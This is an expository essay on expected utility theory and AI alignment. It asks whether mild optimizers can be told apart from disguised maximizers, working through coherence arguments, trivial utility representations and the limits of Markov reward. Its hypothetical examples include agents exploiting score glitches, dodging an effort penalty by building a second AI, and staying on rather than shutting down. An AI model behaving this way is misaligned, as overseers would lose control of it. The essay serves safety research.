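# Why any behavior maximizes some utility function, and how to tell mild optimization from disguised maximization

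## What it means to maximize, and what it means to optimize mildly

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy, and AI researchers often use it to model capable machines. An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, receives observations and takes actions. Its history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every history it could face, including those that never occur. For example, a painting robot's policy covers what it would do if the paint ran out, even if that never happens.

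The actions lead to an outcome, such as a car with a good coat of paint. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It can also assign numbers to whole histories, so that how the agent reached the result counts as well as the result. It matters a good deal which of the two a person means. The theory sets almost no limits on the numbers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, without ruling out any assignment of numbers in advance.

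Actions rarely have certain results, so the theory ranks them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a robot can paint a car with a brush or a spray gun. A clean coat has utility 1, a streaky coat 0.7 and a half-painted car 0.2. The brush always leaves streaks, so its expected utility is 0.7. The spray gun gives a clean coat four times in five and otherwise clogs halfway through, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. A maximizer is an agent that takes the available option with the highest expected utility, so here it uses the spray gun. If the gun clogged half the time, its expected utility would drop to 0.6 and the maximizer would use the brush. The maximizer takes the better option however small the difference, so it would still use the gun if the gun's expected utility were 0.7001.

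This definition concerns only which option the agent takes, so the agent doesn't have to store a utility function or multiply utilities by probabilities. The definition is also an idealization. Arbital's *Other-izing* points out that an agent with limited computing power cannot work out the expected utility of every possible action. A real machine can at most take the best option it finds.

### Painting one car pink

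*Mild optimization*, an undated entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a very capable agent told to paint one car pink. The agent people want paints the car and stops, without filling the galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes mild optimization in much the same way, as achieving the goal pretty well and then stopping rather than searching for the best possible score. Arbital lists thirteen other names for the idea, including "soft optimization" and "good-not-great optimization", which suggests that people had the intuition before they had a definition.

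An agent that stops at "good enough" is desirable because the goals people write down tend to have flaws, and a harder search is more likely to find them. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play a video game by trying to raise its score. If it discovers a glitch that yields a huge score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers cared about. A more capable program is better at finding such glitches. They also describe a system that makes plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but disapprove of one that harms the biosphere by spreading robotic laboratories across the planet.

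Capping the goal is the obvious way to get a mild optimizer, but it fails because it limits only how good an outcome can be, not how much the agent will do for a slightly higher chance of reaching it. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car is then worth nothing, and expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink. A maximizer will therefore choose a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 over one that succeeds with probability 0.999, whatever else the plan involves. Arbital gives an extreme example: if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility.

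One might expect the agent to reach certainty at some point and rest. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains why it would not, using the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film, whose enchanted broomstick keeps pouring water into a cauldron until the workshop floods. Let the broomstick's utility be 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The cauldron looks full. But the broomstick's cameras may be faulty, or its memory corrupt, and a careful reasoner never gives probability exactly 1 to something that could conceivably be false (a principle known as Cromwell's rule). Another bucket therefore raises the probability a little, and so does the one after that. There can be an endless series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

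E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < … < 1,

where E[U | π] stands for the expected utility of following policy π. The broomstick does best by working as hard as it can.

A natural fix is to penalize effort. If each bucket reduces utility by 0.001, the maximizer stops as soon as the next bucket would add less than 0.001 to the probability of a full cauldron. The arithmetic works, but the result depends on what counts as effort. Arbital describes an agent clever enough to find that the option requiring the least effort is to build a second AI to do the hard optimizing. The first agent then expends little effort, but the outcome may be as extreme as before.

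### Limited goals and low impact

Arbital distinguishes mild optimization from having a limited goal, which it calls a Task. An agent can fulfill a Task completely within fixed bounds on space, time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is clearly not a Task. Filling the cauldron looks like one, because it is bounded in space and time and the top score is easy to reach, but it doesn't limit how much effort a maximizer will spend. It does seem to become a Task if the broomstick may follow any policy whose expected utility is at least 0.95, because all policies that meet the threshold then count as equally good. But flooding the workshop also meets the threshold, so a limited goal allows a mild solution without ruling out an extreme one.

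The other idea is low impact. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an agent that avoids disastrous side effects by trying to avoid large side effects of any kind. One way to formalize this is to estimate how far the world under each plan would differ from the world if the agent did nothing, and penalize the plan in proportion to the difference. An agent that minimizes this penalty as hard as it can may behave very strangely. Told to cure cancer with the least possible impact, it might act to keep the Earth's yearly death statistics at their old level, or spread across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would have been in anyway. A mild agent with the same penalty would reduce its impact to a fairly low level and stop there, so it would be less likely to make a subtly flawed penalty fail.

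Mildness alone isn't enough, because an agent that isn't trying very hard could still find an easy plan that ends in galaxies of pink cars. The other two properties help to prevent this, so Arbital recommends combining all three: a small and clearly achievable goal, a penalty on impact, and mild pursuit of both.

The three also apply to different parts of the agent. Arbital's *Limited AGI* treats limited goals and low impact as partly a matter of what the AI wants, and mild optimization as a very general kind of limitation. Under the definitions above, a designer can build a cap or an impact penalty into the utility function and openly have the agent maximize it. Mildness is a claim about how the agent uses the utility function's scores, so a skeptic can dispute it by arguing that the agent is in fact maximizing.

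### The charge of disguised maximization

The usual objection to an agent presented as mild is that it "really" maximizes something less obvious than its stated goal, and therefore keeps a maximizer's dangers. Sometimes the objection is plainly right. The agent with the capped pink-car goal sounds modest but is a maximizer in the full sense. The objection is harder to judge when an agent does not take its top-scoring option, but it has some support even then. Arbital itself says that the quantilizer, an agent that draws at random from the better options, corresponds to a maximizer facing an adversary who can spoil some outcomes.

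The defender replies that everything maximizes something. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any policy maximizes some utility function, even the policy of a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any observed history of behavior. The point also applies to human decisions. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) examines how people use the word "optimal" to justify decisions, and notes that people can frame any decision as the solution to an optimization problem, sometimes by fitting the problem to a decision already made. It warns that calling a decision optimal does not morally justify it. By the same reasoning, a design is not bad merely because it can be called a maximizer.

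If the word "maximizer" fits every agent, a critic cannot use it to show that a design is dangerous. But this reply doesn't show that the design is safe either, since it applies to the paperclip maker as well as the twitching robot, and nobody would accept it as evidence that the paperclip maker is harmless.

The critic fears a narrower class of agent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. If one route to an outcome is blocked, such an agent looks for another. Shah argues that many of the dangers people associate with expected utility maximizers come from agents of this kind, or from agents that explicitly maximize a reward signal. The twitching robot is neither. So for the charge to matter, a critic has to name the utility function,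 say whether it ranks results in the world or whole histories, and explain what dangerous behavior follows from it.

### What a useful criterion must do

Settling such a dispute requires a criterion for telling mild agents from disguised maximizers, and some possible behavior must be able to show that an agent is not a disguised maximizer. In the forum discussion *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant wanted to know what observation would count against the utility model itself, rather than show that a particular agent departs from it. A definition can lose this property without anyone noticing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers the proposal that an agent has a goal if the hypothesis that it is optimizing for that goal predicts its behavior well. Suppose the hypothesis is that a stone has the goal of getting cheese. The stone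 cannot move, so nothing it does could bring the cheese closer, and its best possible behavior looks the same as random behavior. Without some further condition, the definition makes every agent goal-directed toward everything it cannot influence.

A criterion can meet that demand and still sort agents badly. Suppose we call an agent mild if its utility has an upper limit. This rule excludes some agents, such as one that values every additional paperclip equally, and anyone who has an agent's utility formula can check whether it qualifies. But the rule also classifies the broomstick that floods the workshop as mild. The criterion has to separate more dangerous agents from less dangerous ones, because the critic and the designer were arguing about danger.

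People must also be able to apply the criterion to an actual agent, which may be the hardest of the three demands to meet. A policy covers every history the agent could face, and nobody can observe more than a tiny fraction of them. Tests on a weak agent can also mislead us about a stronger one, as an example in Arbital's discussion of low impact shows. Suppose designers penalize an agent for the number of things it causally affects. A weak agent with a crude model of the world sees only a few effects of its actions, so the penalty steers it toward plans with few side effects and the tests go well. A stronger agent works out that every act affects everything at least slightly, so all its plans carry the same penalty and the penalty no longer influences which one it picks.

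Researchers have worked on four kinds of test, and they meet these demands to different degrees:

- One can measure how much better a goal predicts the agent's behavior than some rival explanation does.
- One can look inside the agent for an optimizer in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, that is, for an internal search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents.
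- One can change the agent's options, by blocking its usual route or offering a more extreme one, and watch whether it finds a new way to the same result.
- One can compare the outcomes the agent brings about with those a trusted source, such as a human worker, would have produced, and measure how far it has moved them.

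## Writing down a utility function that a given behavior maximizes

The proof that every policy maximizes some utility function is short enough to check by hand. Shah starts with an agent whose policy gives exactly one action for every history. For each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent receives one of these numbers at every step, and the utility of a whole history is their sum. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical feedback, call the number for a single step a reward. A utility function like this one, built from a behavior so that the behavior maximizes it, is a *trivial representation* of that behavior.

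To see that the policy is optimal, suppose the agent acts for T steps. Each step is worth at most 1, so a history is worth at most T. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is T, the maximum. A policy with any chance of departing from the original gets less than T in some histories, so its expected utility is lower. If the agent acts forever, several policies may have infinite total reward, so one has to discount by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. Counting steps from 0, the highest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ), and the same argument applies.

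The proof doesn't use probabilities, so it holds whatever the agent expects to happen. A painting robot gets T whether its spray gun clogs one time in five or one time in two, as long as the robot does what its policy prescribes after a clog.

Suppose a robot can paint (P) or wait (W) at each of three steps, and its policy is to paint, then wait, then paint, regardless of what it sees. Let the utility U of a sequence be the number of its actions that match PWP. Then PWP has utility 3 and the other seven sequences have 2, 1 or 0, so the robot maximizes U even though it's hard to think of a purpose that its behavior serves.

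### An agent that can end its own run

The proof assumed that the number of steps doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose the robot can also switch itself off. Its policy is to do so at the first step if the car is already pink, and to wait at any later step if it is still running. The car is pink. If the robot follows its policy, it gets 1 and the run ends. If it waits at the first step instead, it gets 0 for that step and 1 for waiting at each of the next two, for a total of 2. A maximizer of U would therefore keep running, even though U was supposed to represent a robot that shuts itself down.

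A co-author of an earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, noticed the gap. Shah had remarked that the construction was not new and pointed to the bottom of page 6 of that paper. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose there to train a model of what users want and use its scores as rewards, so they need to show that a suitable reward function exists. They let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend. If H is not empty, they argue, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, and an agent that maximizes this reward will behave acceptably.

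The co-author's fix follows from that wording. Once an agent has taken a wrong action, every longer history contains that action, so the agent should get 0 at all later steps. Shah agreed and explained that the original version assumed an agent that never stops, and that either version works for such an agent.

With the repair, a history's utility is the number of steps the agent completes before its first deviation. Until a rival policy first disagrees with the original, the two face the same histories with the same probabilities and collect the same rewards. At the first disagreement the original gets 1 and the rival gets 0, and the rival gets nothing afterward. So the rival can't score higher, even if it runs for longer. For example, the robot that switches itself off gets 1 and the one that refuses gets 0.

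For the robot that paints, waits and paints, the two versions compare as follows:

| Actions | Original utility | Repaired utility |
|---|---|---|
| PWP | 3 | 3 |
| PWW | 2 | 2 |
| PPP | 2 | 1 |
| PPW | 1 | 1 |
| WWP | 2 | 0 |
| WPP | 1 | 0 |
| WWW | 1 | 0 |
| WPW | 0 | 0 |

The last four rows show a drawback of the repair. If the robot waits by mistake at the first step, everything it could do afterwards is worth 0, so the repaired function gives it no reason to return to its policy. Under the original function, it would still do best to wait and then paint.

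Changing the sign avoids both problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives reward 0 for any action the policy might take and −1 for any other action. The best possible total is 0, and an agent gets it by following the policy, however long the run lasts. The agent gains nothing by staying switched on, and after a slip it still loses less by returning to the policy. The paper proves the result for policies that depend only on the current state, but the same construction works for policies that depend on the whole history.

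Leike and colleagues used such a proof to argue that good behavior can in principle result from maximizing a reward. Shah used it to argue that being a maximizer does not make an agent dangerous. Both arguments work because the construction covers any behavior, power-seeking or not, as Skalse and colleagues remark.

### Constant utility and the need for a unique optimum

An even simpler way to make an agent a maximizer is to give every history the same utility, say 0. We can write this function down without observing the agent, because every policy has expected utility 0 and is therefore optimal.

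The problem came up early in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that rewards depend on the state the agent is in, and let V(s) be the expected discounted total of rewards from state s onward if the agent follows the policy. Then the policy is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every alternative action,

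E[V(next state) | the policy's action] ≥ E[V(next state) | the alternative action].

If the reward is the same in every state, so is V, and the two sides are equal. A constant reward function therefore always passes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring, among the functions that pass, one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin.

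A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher, so several policies can be optimal at once. Under a constant utility function, a robot that paints one car and stops is optimal, and so is one that fills the galaxies with pink cars. If ties are allowed, the claim that an agent maximizes U may therefore be compatible with any behavior. But if the agent's policy must be the only optimal one, anyone who knows U and how the environment works can determine what the agent does, given enough computing power.

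The constant function fails this stricter test, but the indicator function U, which is 1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for the rest, passes because one can recover the policy by finding the actions where U is 1. This U is just the policy in another notation, and excluding it too requires limits on what utility may depend on.

### The twitching robot and the limits of randomness

The twitching robot, Shah's best-known example, has a random number generator wired to its motors. One reader objected that such a robot could still be a threat, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might try to gain control of resources to keep itself working. But that would be a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, and Shah agrees that a very intelligent version of it would be dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains that the utility function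 of the robot that just twitches is 1 for whatever its actual twitches bring about and 0 for anything else, so twitching more, or for longer, would not raise its score.

Assigning a utility of 1 to the recorded sequence of movements and 0 to every other sequence works well for a robot that follows a fixed list of movements, but not for one that moves at random. Suppose a robot jerks left or right ten times, with equal probability each time, and an observer then writes down this function for the sequence it produced. Before the run, the probability of that exact sequence was 1 in 1,024, so the robot's expected utility was 1/1,024. A robot with the same ten movements stored in its memory would have had an expected utility of 1, so the random robot was far from maximizing the function's expected value.

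Choosing a cleverer function doesn't help much, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities with which an agent chooses. Suppose that after some history the agent takes action i with probability pᵢ, and let Qᵢ be the expected utility of taking action i and then carrying on. The agent's expected utility is

p₁Q₁ + p₂Q₂ + … + pₙQₙ.

This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the largest Qᵢ. It equals the largest only if every action that the agent might take has that same value. If the robot flips a fair coin to choose between a brush with expected utility 0.7 and a spray gun with 0.84, its expected utility is 0.77, which is worse than always using the gun. The coin-flipper is optimal only if the brush and the gun have the same expected utility, and then always using the brush is just as good. So an agent that truly randomizes can be optimal, but it can never be the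 only optimal agent.

Skalse and colleagues state the general fact behind this, which is that a policy's value is linear in the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), a paper on agents that learn to play games against one another, notes that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, so an expected utility maximizer never needs to randomize.

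Their construction assigns 0 to every action the policy might take and penalizes all others, so all policies that keep to those actions tie. If the twitching robot's random number generator can produce any motor command, there are no other actions to penalize, and the function is 0 everywhere. The robot maximizes it only in the sense that every agent maximizes a constant function.

The stronger claim, that the robot's policy is the only one that maximizes some utility function, holds if we count the generator as part of the robot's surroundings and its numbers as observations. The policy is then to make whichever move corresponds to the latest number. This is deterministic, so the indicator construction makes it the unique optimum. The machine itself hasn't changed, so whether it is the sole maximizer of some utility function or one of many depends on where the observer draws the agent's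 boundary.

This matters for mild designs because some of them, such as the quantilizer, randomize on purpose. Any safety the quantilizer has comes from its random draw. If the draw counts as the agent's own choice, then under any utility function that makes the quantilizer optimal, always picking any single option it might draw is just as good. Calling the quantilizer a maximizer on that basis leaves out the probabilities that define the design.

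### Options described finely enough

Philosophers had already found a version of this freedom when they asked whether a person's choices could ever prove that the person is inconsistent. John Broome and James Dreier both discuss a traveler who chooses staying home over a trip to Rome, and Rome over a mountaineering trip, but chooses mountaineering over staying home because staying home would be cowardly. The traveler seems to rank home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home, and no assignment of a number to each option can represent that circular ranking.

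A traveler might choose home over Rome, Rome over the mountains, and the mountains over home. No utility function over these three options fits the choices, because they form a cycle. One does fit if staying home when the alternative is the mountains counts as a separate outcome, since only then is staying home cowardly. All three choices maximize utility if staying home has utility 3 when the alternative is Rome and 0 when it is the mountains, while Rome has utility 2 and the mountains 1. The traveler seems reasonable, so it would be odd to forbid this finer description.

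But the same move works for anyone, including people with no such reason. In *Rational preference*, Dreier imagines someone who chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. The Y in the first choice and the Y in the second are offered at different times, with different alternatives, and may differ in other ways. They therefore need not be the same option, so nobody could reveal circular preferences through behavior alone. Dreier worries that describing options this finely "threatens to trivialize the axioms", the consistency rules on which expected utility theory rests.

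The indicator construction describes each situation as finely as possible, by its full history. A history grows with every step, so an agent never faces the same one twice, and a choice it makes today can't conflict with one it made yesterday. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from rules of consistent choice, but when outcomes are certain, even those rules exclude almost no behavior described this way.

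Broome counts two options as different only if the difference could justify a preference between them. Whether an option is cowardly could justify a preference, but the day of the week usually couldn't. Dreier suggests asking people whether they had the finer distinction in mind. If they say that staying home is the same option whatever the alternative was, their choices are inconsistent after all. Both approaches rely on information beyond the choices, either a judgment about good reasons or the person's own account.

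### Why preferring the simplest goal is not enough

When many utility functions fit the same behavior, it's natural to pick the simplest. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) does something similar for reward machines, which are small automata that track progress through a task and set the rewards accordingly. The paper calls inferring a reward machine from a policy ill-posed, since several machines can make the same policy optimal. It defines a minimal machine as one with the fewest nodes among those that lead to the same behavior.

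That approach assumes that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people make mistakes. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π then looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

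Three silly pairs always fit:

- A planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, together with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with the indicator function for π.
- A planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, together with the negative of the indicator function.

The agent is perfectly rational on the second reading and always makes the worst possible choice on the third, even though its behavior is the same.

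A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the three silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, a short extra piece of code can run its planner on its reward function to produce the policy, and a little more code can turn the policy into any of the silly pairs. Each silly pair's program is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it. These two are about equally simple, so an observer who relies on simplicity also can't tell whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

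This part of the argument is a proof, given a programming language in which the steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the silly ones, since it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. This may not be true of machines. A chess program that searches for high-scoring moves might have a sensible description about as short as any other. But if the sensible and silly descriptions were equally short, simplicity would still not be a reason to choose the sensible one.

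This result applies to the charge of disguised maximization. Suppose a robot paints one car reasonably well and stops. A designer may describe it as wanting pink cars and settling for the first plan that is good enough, while a critic may describe it as fully maximizing some other function. These are two planner-reward pairs for the same policy, so both fit everything the robot does, and its behavior can't decide between them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, watching the robot in more environments wouldn't help either. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing one, and can't get these from observation alone. How much of an agent's goals and beliefs one can recover from its behavior is still an open question, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, invites mathematicians to work on it.

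### Predicting the next action

Critics usually call an agent a maximizer to predict something about it, for instance that it will resist being switched off. A trivial representation can't support such a prediction. Suppose an observer has watched the robot paint, wait and paint, and wants to know what it will do at the fourth step. One policy that fits the record has the robot paint next, and another has it wait. Each policy has its own indicator function, and both functions give the record so far the highest possible score. The observer can identify the right function only by finding out what the robot does at the fourth step.

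Knowing the entire policy doesn't make the function any more useful. An agent built to maximize U would have to work out what the original policy would do, assign that action a value of 1, and take it. It would act the same way without assigning the value. One critic nicknamed this construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

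U is just as uninformative about second choices. It assigns 0 to every action except the one the policy chooses, so if that action becomes impossible, the remaining actions all give the same immediate reward. An agent that wants a pink car would use a brush if the spray gun were gone, but nothing in U distinguishes using the brush from spinning in circles.

Claims about second choices can also be false in a way that claims about first choices can't. Skalse and colleagues work through a tiny world with two states, which one can picture as rooms A and B. At each step the agent goes to A or to B, rewards may depend on the room it is in and the action it takes, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. The agent starts in either room with equal probability. Leaving aside random choices and memory, it has four policies: always go to A, always go to B, stay put, or switch rooms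 every time. Any of these can come first under some reward function. But there are 24 ways to rank the four without ties, and reward functions can produce only half of them. Writing J for the value of a policy, the rewards always satisfy

½ J(always A) + ½ J(always B) = ¾ J(stay) + ¼ J(switch).

So no reward function can rank both staying and switching above the other two. An agent whose choices showed that ranking would not be maximizing a reward of this kind. The restriction disappears if utility can depend on the whole history.

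## Restricting the utility function so that the claim can be false

A critic who claims that an agent is maximizing can make the claim testable by fixing in advance what the utility function may depend on. The less of a run the function may depend on, the fewer behaviors it can fit, and any behavior it can't fit would refute the claim. Every such restriction also excludes some goals that people have, so the critic has to decide which goals to leave out.

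### From whole histories to final outcomes

The loosest option lets utility depend on the whole history. Every deterministic policy then maximizes some utility function, as the indicator function shows. The advantage of this option is that it can represent any goal. A person can care about keeping promises, never pressing a certain button or how a court reaches its verdict, and all of these are facts about histories.

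A stricter option gives a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s and adds up the discounted rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and what color the car is. Researchers call this reward *Markov* because it doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state. If an action is best in a state once, it is best there every time, so a policy that relies on memory can't be the only optimal one. Any policy without memory can still be made optimal, because the indicator function can reward whatever action the policy takes in each state. If a robot promised a customer a pink car last week and the present state doesn't record the promise, no Markov reward can favor keeping it.

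One can also let rewards depend only on states, which excludes even some policies without memory. Suppose an agent can go to room A or room B at every step. If rewards depend on actions, switching rooms every time can be the best policy. It can't be if rewards depend only on the room, because the agent should then go to the more valuable room and stay there, and all policies tie if the rooms are worth the same. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to set aside policies that alternate between two such states.

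Excluding cycles of this kind is often sensible. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to beat the previous day's time but doesn't mind getting slower. The best policy for that goal is to slow down and speed up again forever, which no reward for speed alone would favor. But rewards on states also exclude rules about the agent's own actions. If a red button and a green button have exactly the same effects, no reward on states can give a robot a reason to avoid the red one.

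The tightest restriction lets utility depend only on the state in which the run ends. Two policies that end in the same state then always tie, so the claim becomes that the agent reaches a final state it ranks above all the others it could have reached. One run can't refute this, since we can always rank its final state highest, but two runs can. If the robot leaves a pink car on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, and it could have produced either color on both days, then no strict ranking of colors fits both runs. This restriction also prevents the utility function from valuing how a result is reached, so a court that reaches the right verdict by drawing lots scores as well as one that weighs the evidence.

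The agents that critics fear most, such as the paperclip maker and the enchanted broomstick, still count as utility maximizers under the tightest restriction, because each acts only to bring about a final result. A robot that repeats a fixed list of twitches doesn't, because its final state depends on where it starts.

### A watchman with two rooms to check

Suppose a watchman robot starts in a middle room, M. From M it can go left to room L or right to room R, and both lead only back to M. Its policy is to alternate between checking L and R, starting with L.

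Let the reward depend on the room, with values r(L) and r(R). Every policy visits M at the same steps, so M makes no difference to the comparison. The robot enters a side room at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and a reward at step t counts γᵗ. Comparing alternation with the two policies that always choose the same side gives

V(always L) − V(alternate) = γ³ (r(L) − r(R)) / (1 − γ⁴)

V(always R) − V(alternate) = γ (r(R) − r(L)) / (1 − γ⁴).

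If one room is worth more than the other, always going to that room beats alternating between L and R. If they are worth the same, always going to L, always going to R, and alternating all tie. So alternation is never the only optimal policy. Rewarding actions as well as rooms doesn't change this, since a trip to L and back is still worth the same every time.

A utility function on histories can fit this behavior. It gives the robot 1 for every visit to a side room other than the one it visited last, and counts the first visit only if it is to L. The robot scores on every visit by alternating, and any other policy misses at least once. The building's owner would also ask for alternation, so we shouldn't conclude that the robot has no goal just because no reward on rooms fits its behavior.

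A designer can get the same result with a reward on states by adding a little memory to the state. If the state records whether the robot's current side room differs from the last one, a reward for "different" makes alternation the only optimal policy. Reward machines work this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-based reward into an ordinary Markov one. In its example, an agent has to collect gold or platinum and then reach a marketplace. The machine tracks what the agent has collected, so it can give a reward of 1 for gold, 1.1 for platinum and nothing if the agent acts in the wrong order.

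Critics can also add the entire history to the state, and then a reward on states can again fit any deterministic policy. A very detailed physical description may have the same effect unintentionally, because scuff marks and computer logs record much of what the robot did. The restriction therefore rules out some behavior only if the critic chooses a fairly coarse description of states before looking at the behavior.

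### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through a Markov reward. They left out history-based rewards, partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length that such rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey in some environments.

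Some of these failures are technicalities. For example, two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches always have the same value, so no reward can favor one over the other. In a more interesting example with two states and two actions, the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. This could be a robot that repeatedly passes two cars in turn and should choose exactly one of them to paint. The state records which car is in front of the robot, but not what the robot does at the other car.

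Write PW for the policy of painting at the first car and waiting at the second, and name the other three policies in the same way. The robot passes the cars at the same times whatever it does, so the values J of the four policies satisfy

J(PW) + J(WP) = J(PP) + J(WW).

If PW and WP are both optimal, the left side is twice the maximum, so PP and WW must be optimal too. A designer can still get exactly one painted car by making PW the only optimal policy. But no Markov reward can express that exactly one car should be painted and that it doesn't matter which.

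Suppose instead that the robot should paint *at least* one car. The same equation shows that PP, PW and WP can't all be optimal unless WW is too. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable ones. A reward for each act of painting meets this standard, because PP scores highest, followed by PW and WP, with WW last. But a maximizer with that reward always paints both cars, which is the most extreme of the acceptable policies.

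Anyone who knows how a finite environment works can check whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that starts from a set of acceptable policies and computes how often each of them, and each policy that differs from one of them in a single action, can be expected to visit each state. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others. They tested 200 random sets of policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set became less alike.

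Some tasks provably have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. Fitting a separate reward function to each environment therefore gives a critic no basis for expecting the agent to carry its goal into a new one.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express three classes of task: those that balance several objectives, those that depend on risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and Ho report a more general theorem that Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023. Preferences over policies fit a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, this condition requires that adding the same step before two possible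 futures multiplies the difference in their value by γ, so the step can't reverse which future is preferred. The watchman violates it by preferring R after visiting L and L after visiting R.

Markov reward is one of many ways to state an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of them pair by pair to determine whether each can express everything the other can. In their own overview, Abel and Ho list satisficing among the kinds of goal that can express more than Markov rewards. So a critic who wants to restate a satisficer's goal as maximization may have to let utility depend on more than the current state and action.

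### Preferring short utility functions

Instead of restricting what the utility function depends on, a critic can restrict its length. This seems to exclude the indicator function, which has to contain the whole policy. Suppose a robot sees one of ten camera images at each of six steps. It can face 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,110 sequences of images. A table of its policy needs an entry for each, and so does a lookup table for the indicator function. The utility function "the car is pink at the end" takes one line, although the policy that best achieves it might fill the table.

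One could therefore call an agent a maximizer only if its utility function is much shorter than its policy. The trouble is how to measure length. Counting table entries makes almost any policy look long, even the watchman's, which fits in a sentence. By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, the length K of the shortest program, much of the gap disappears, because a program can find an optimal policy π by searching:

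K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(environment) + c,

where c covers the search routine. Perfect chess has a short program, for instance, which searches every possible game. If the measure also counted running time, the gap would return. Scoring a finished game is quick, but as far as anyone knows, finding perfect moves takes an enormous search or an enormous table.

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same function differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which the program for their favorite utility function is the single symbol "0".

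Even with less contrived languages, the choice of language can change whether one behavior is simpler to describe than another. In a language with words for the rooms L and R, "always L" is shorter than a description of the watchman's alternation. In a language whose basic words are "same" and "other", the descriptions are equally long: "L, then always same" and "L, then always other". Armstrong and Mindermann call the choice of a reasonable language a long-standing open problem. In practice, a critic should choose the language before looking at the agent and give weight only to large differences in length. A utility function with a million entries is a poor explanation in any ordinary language, but symbol counts shouldn't decide between two one-line functions.

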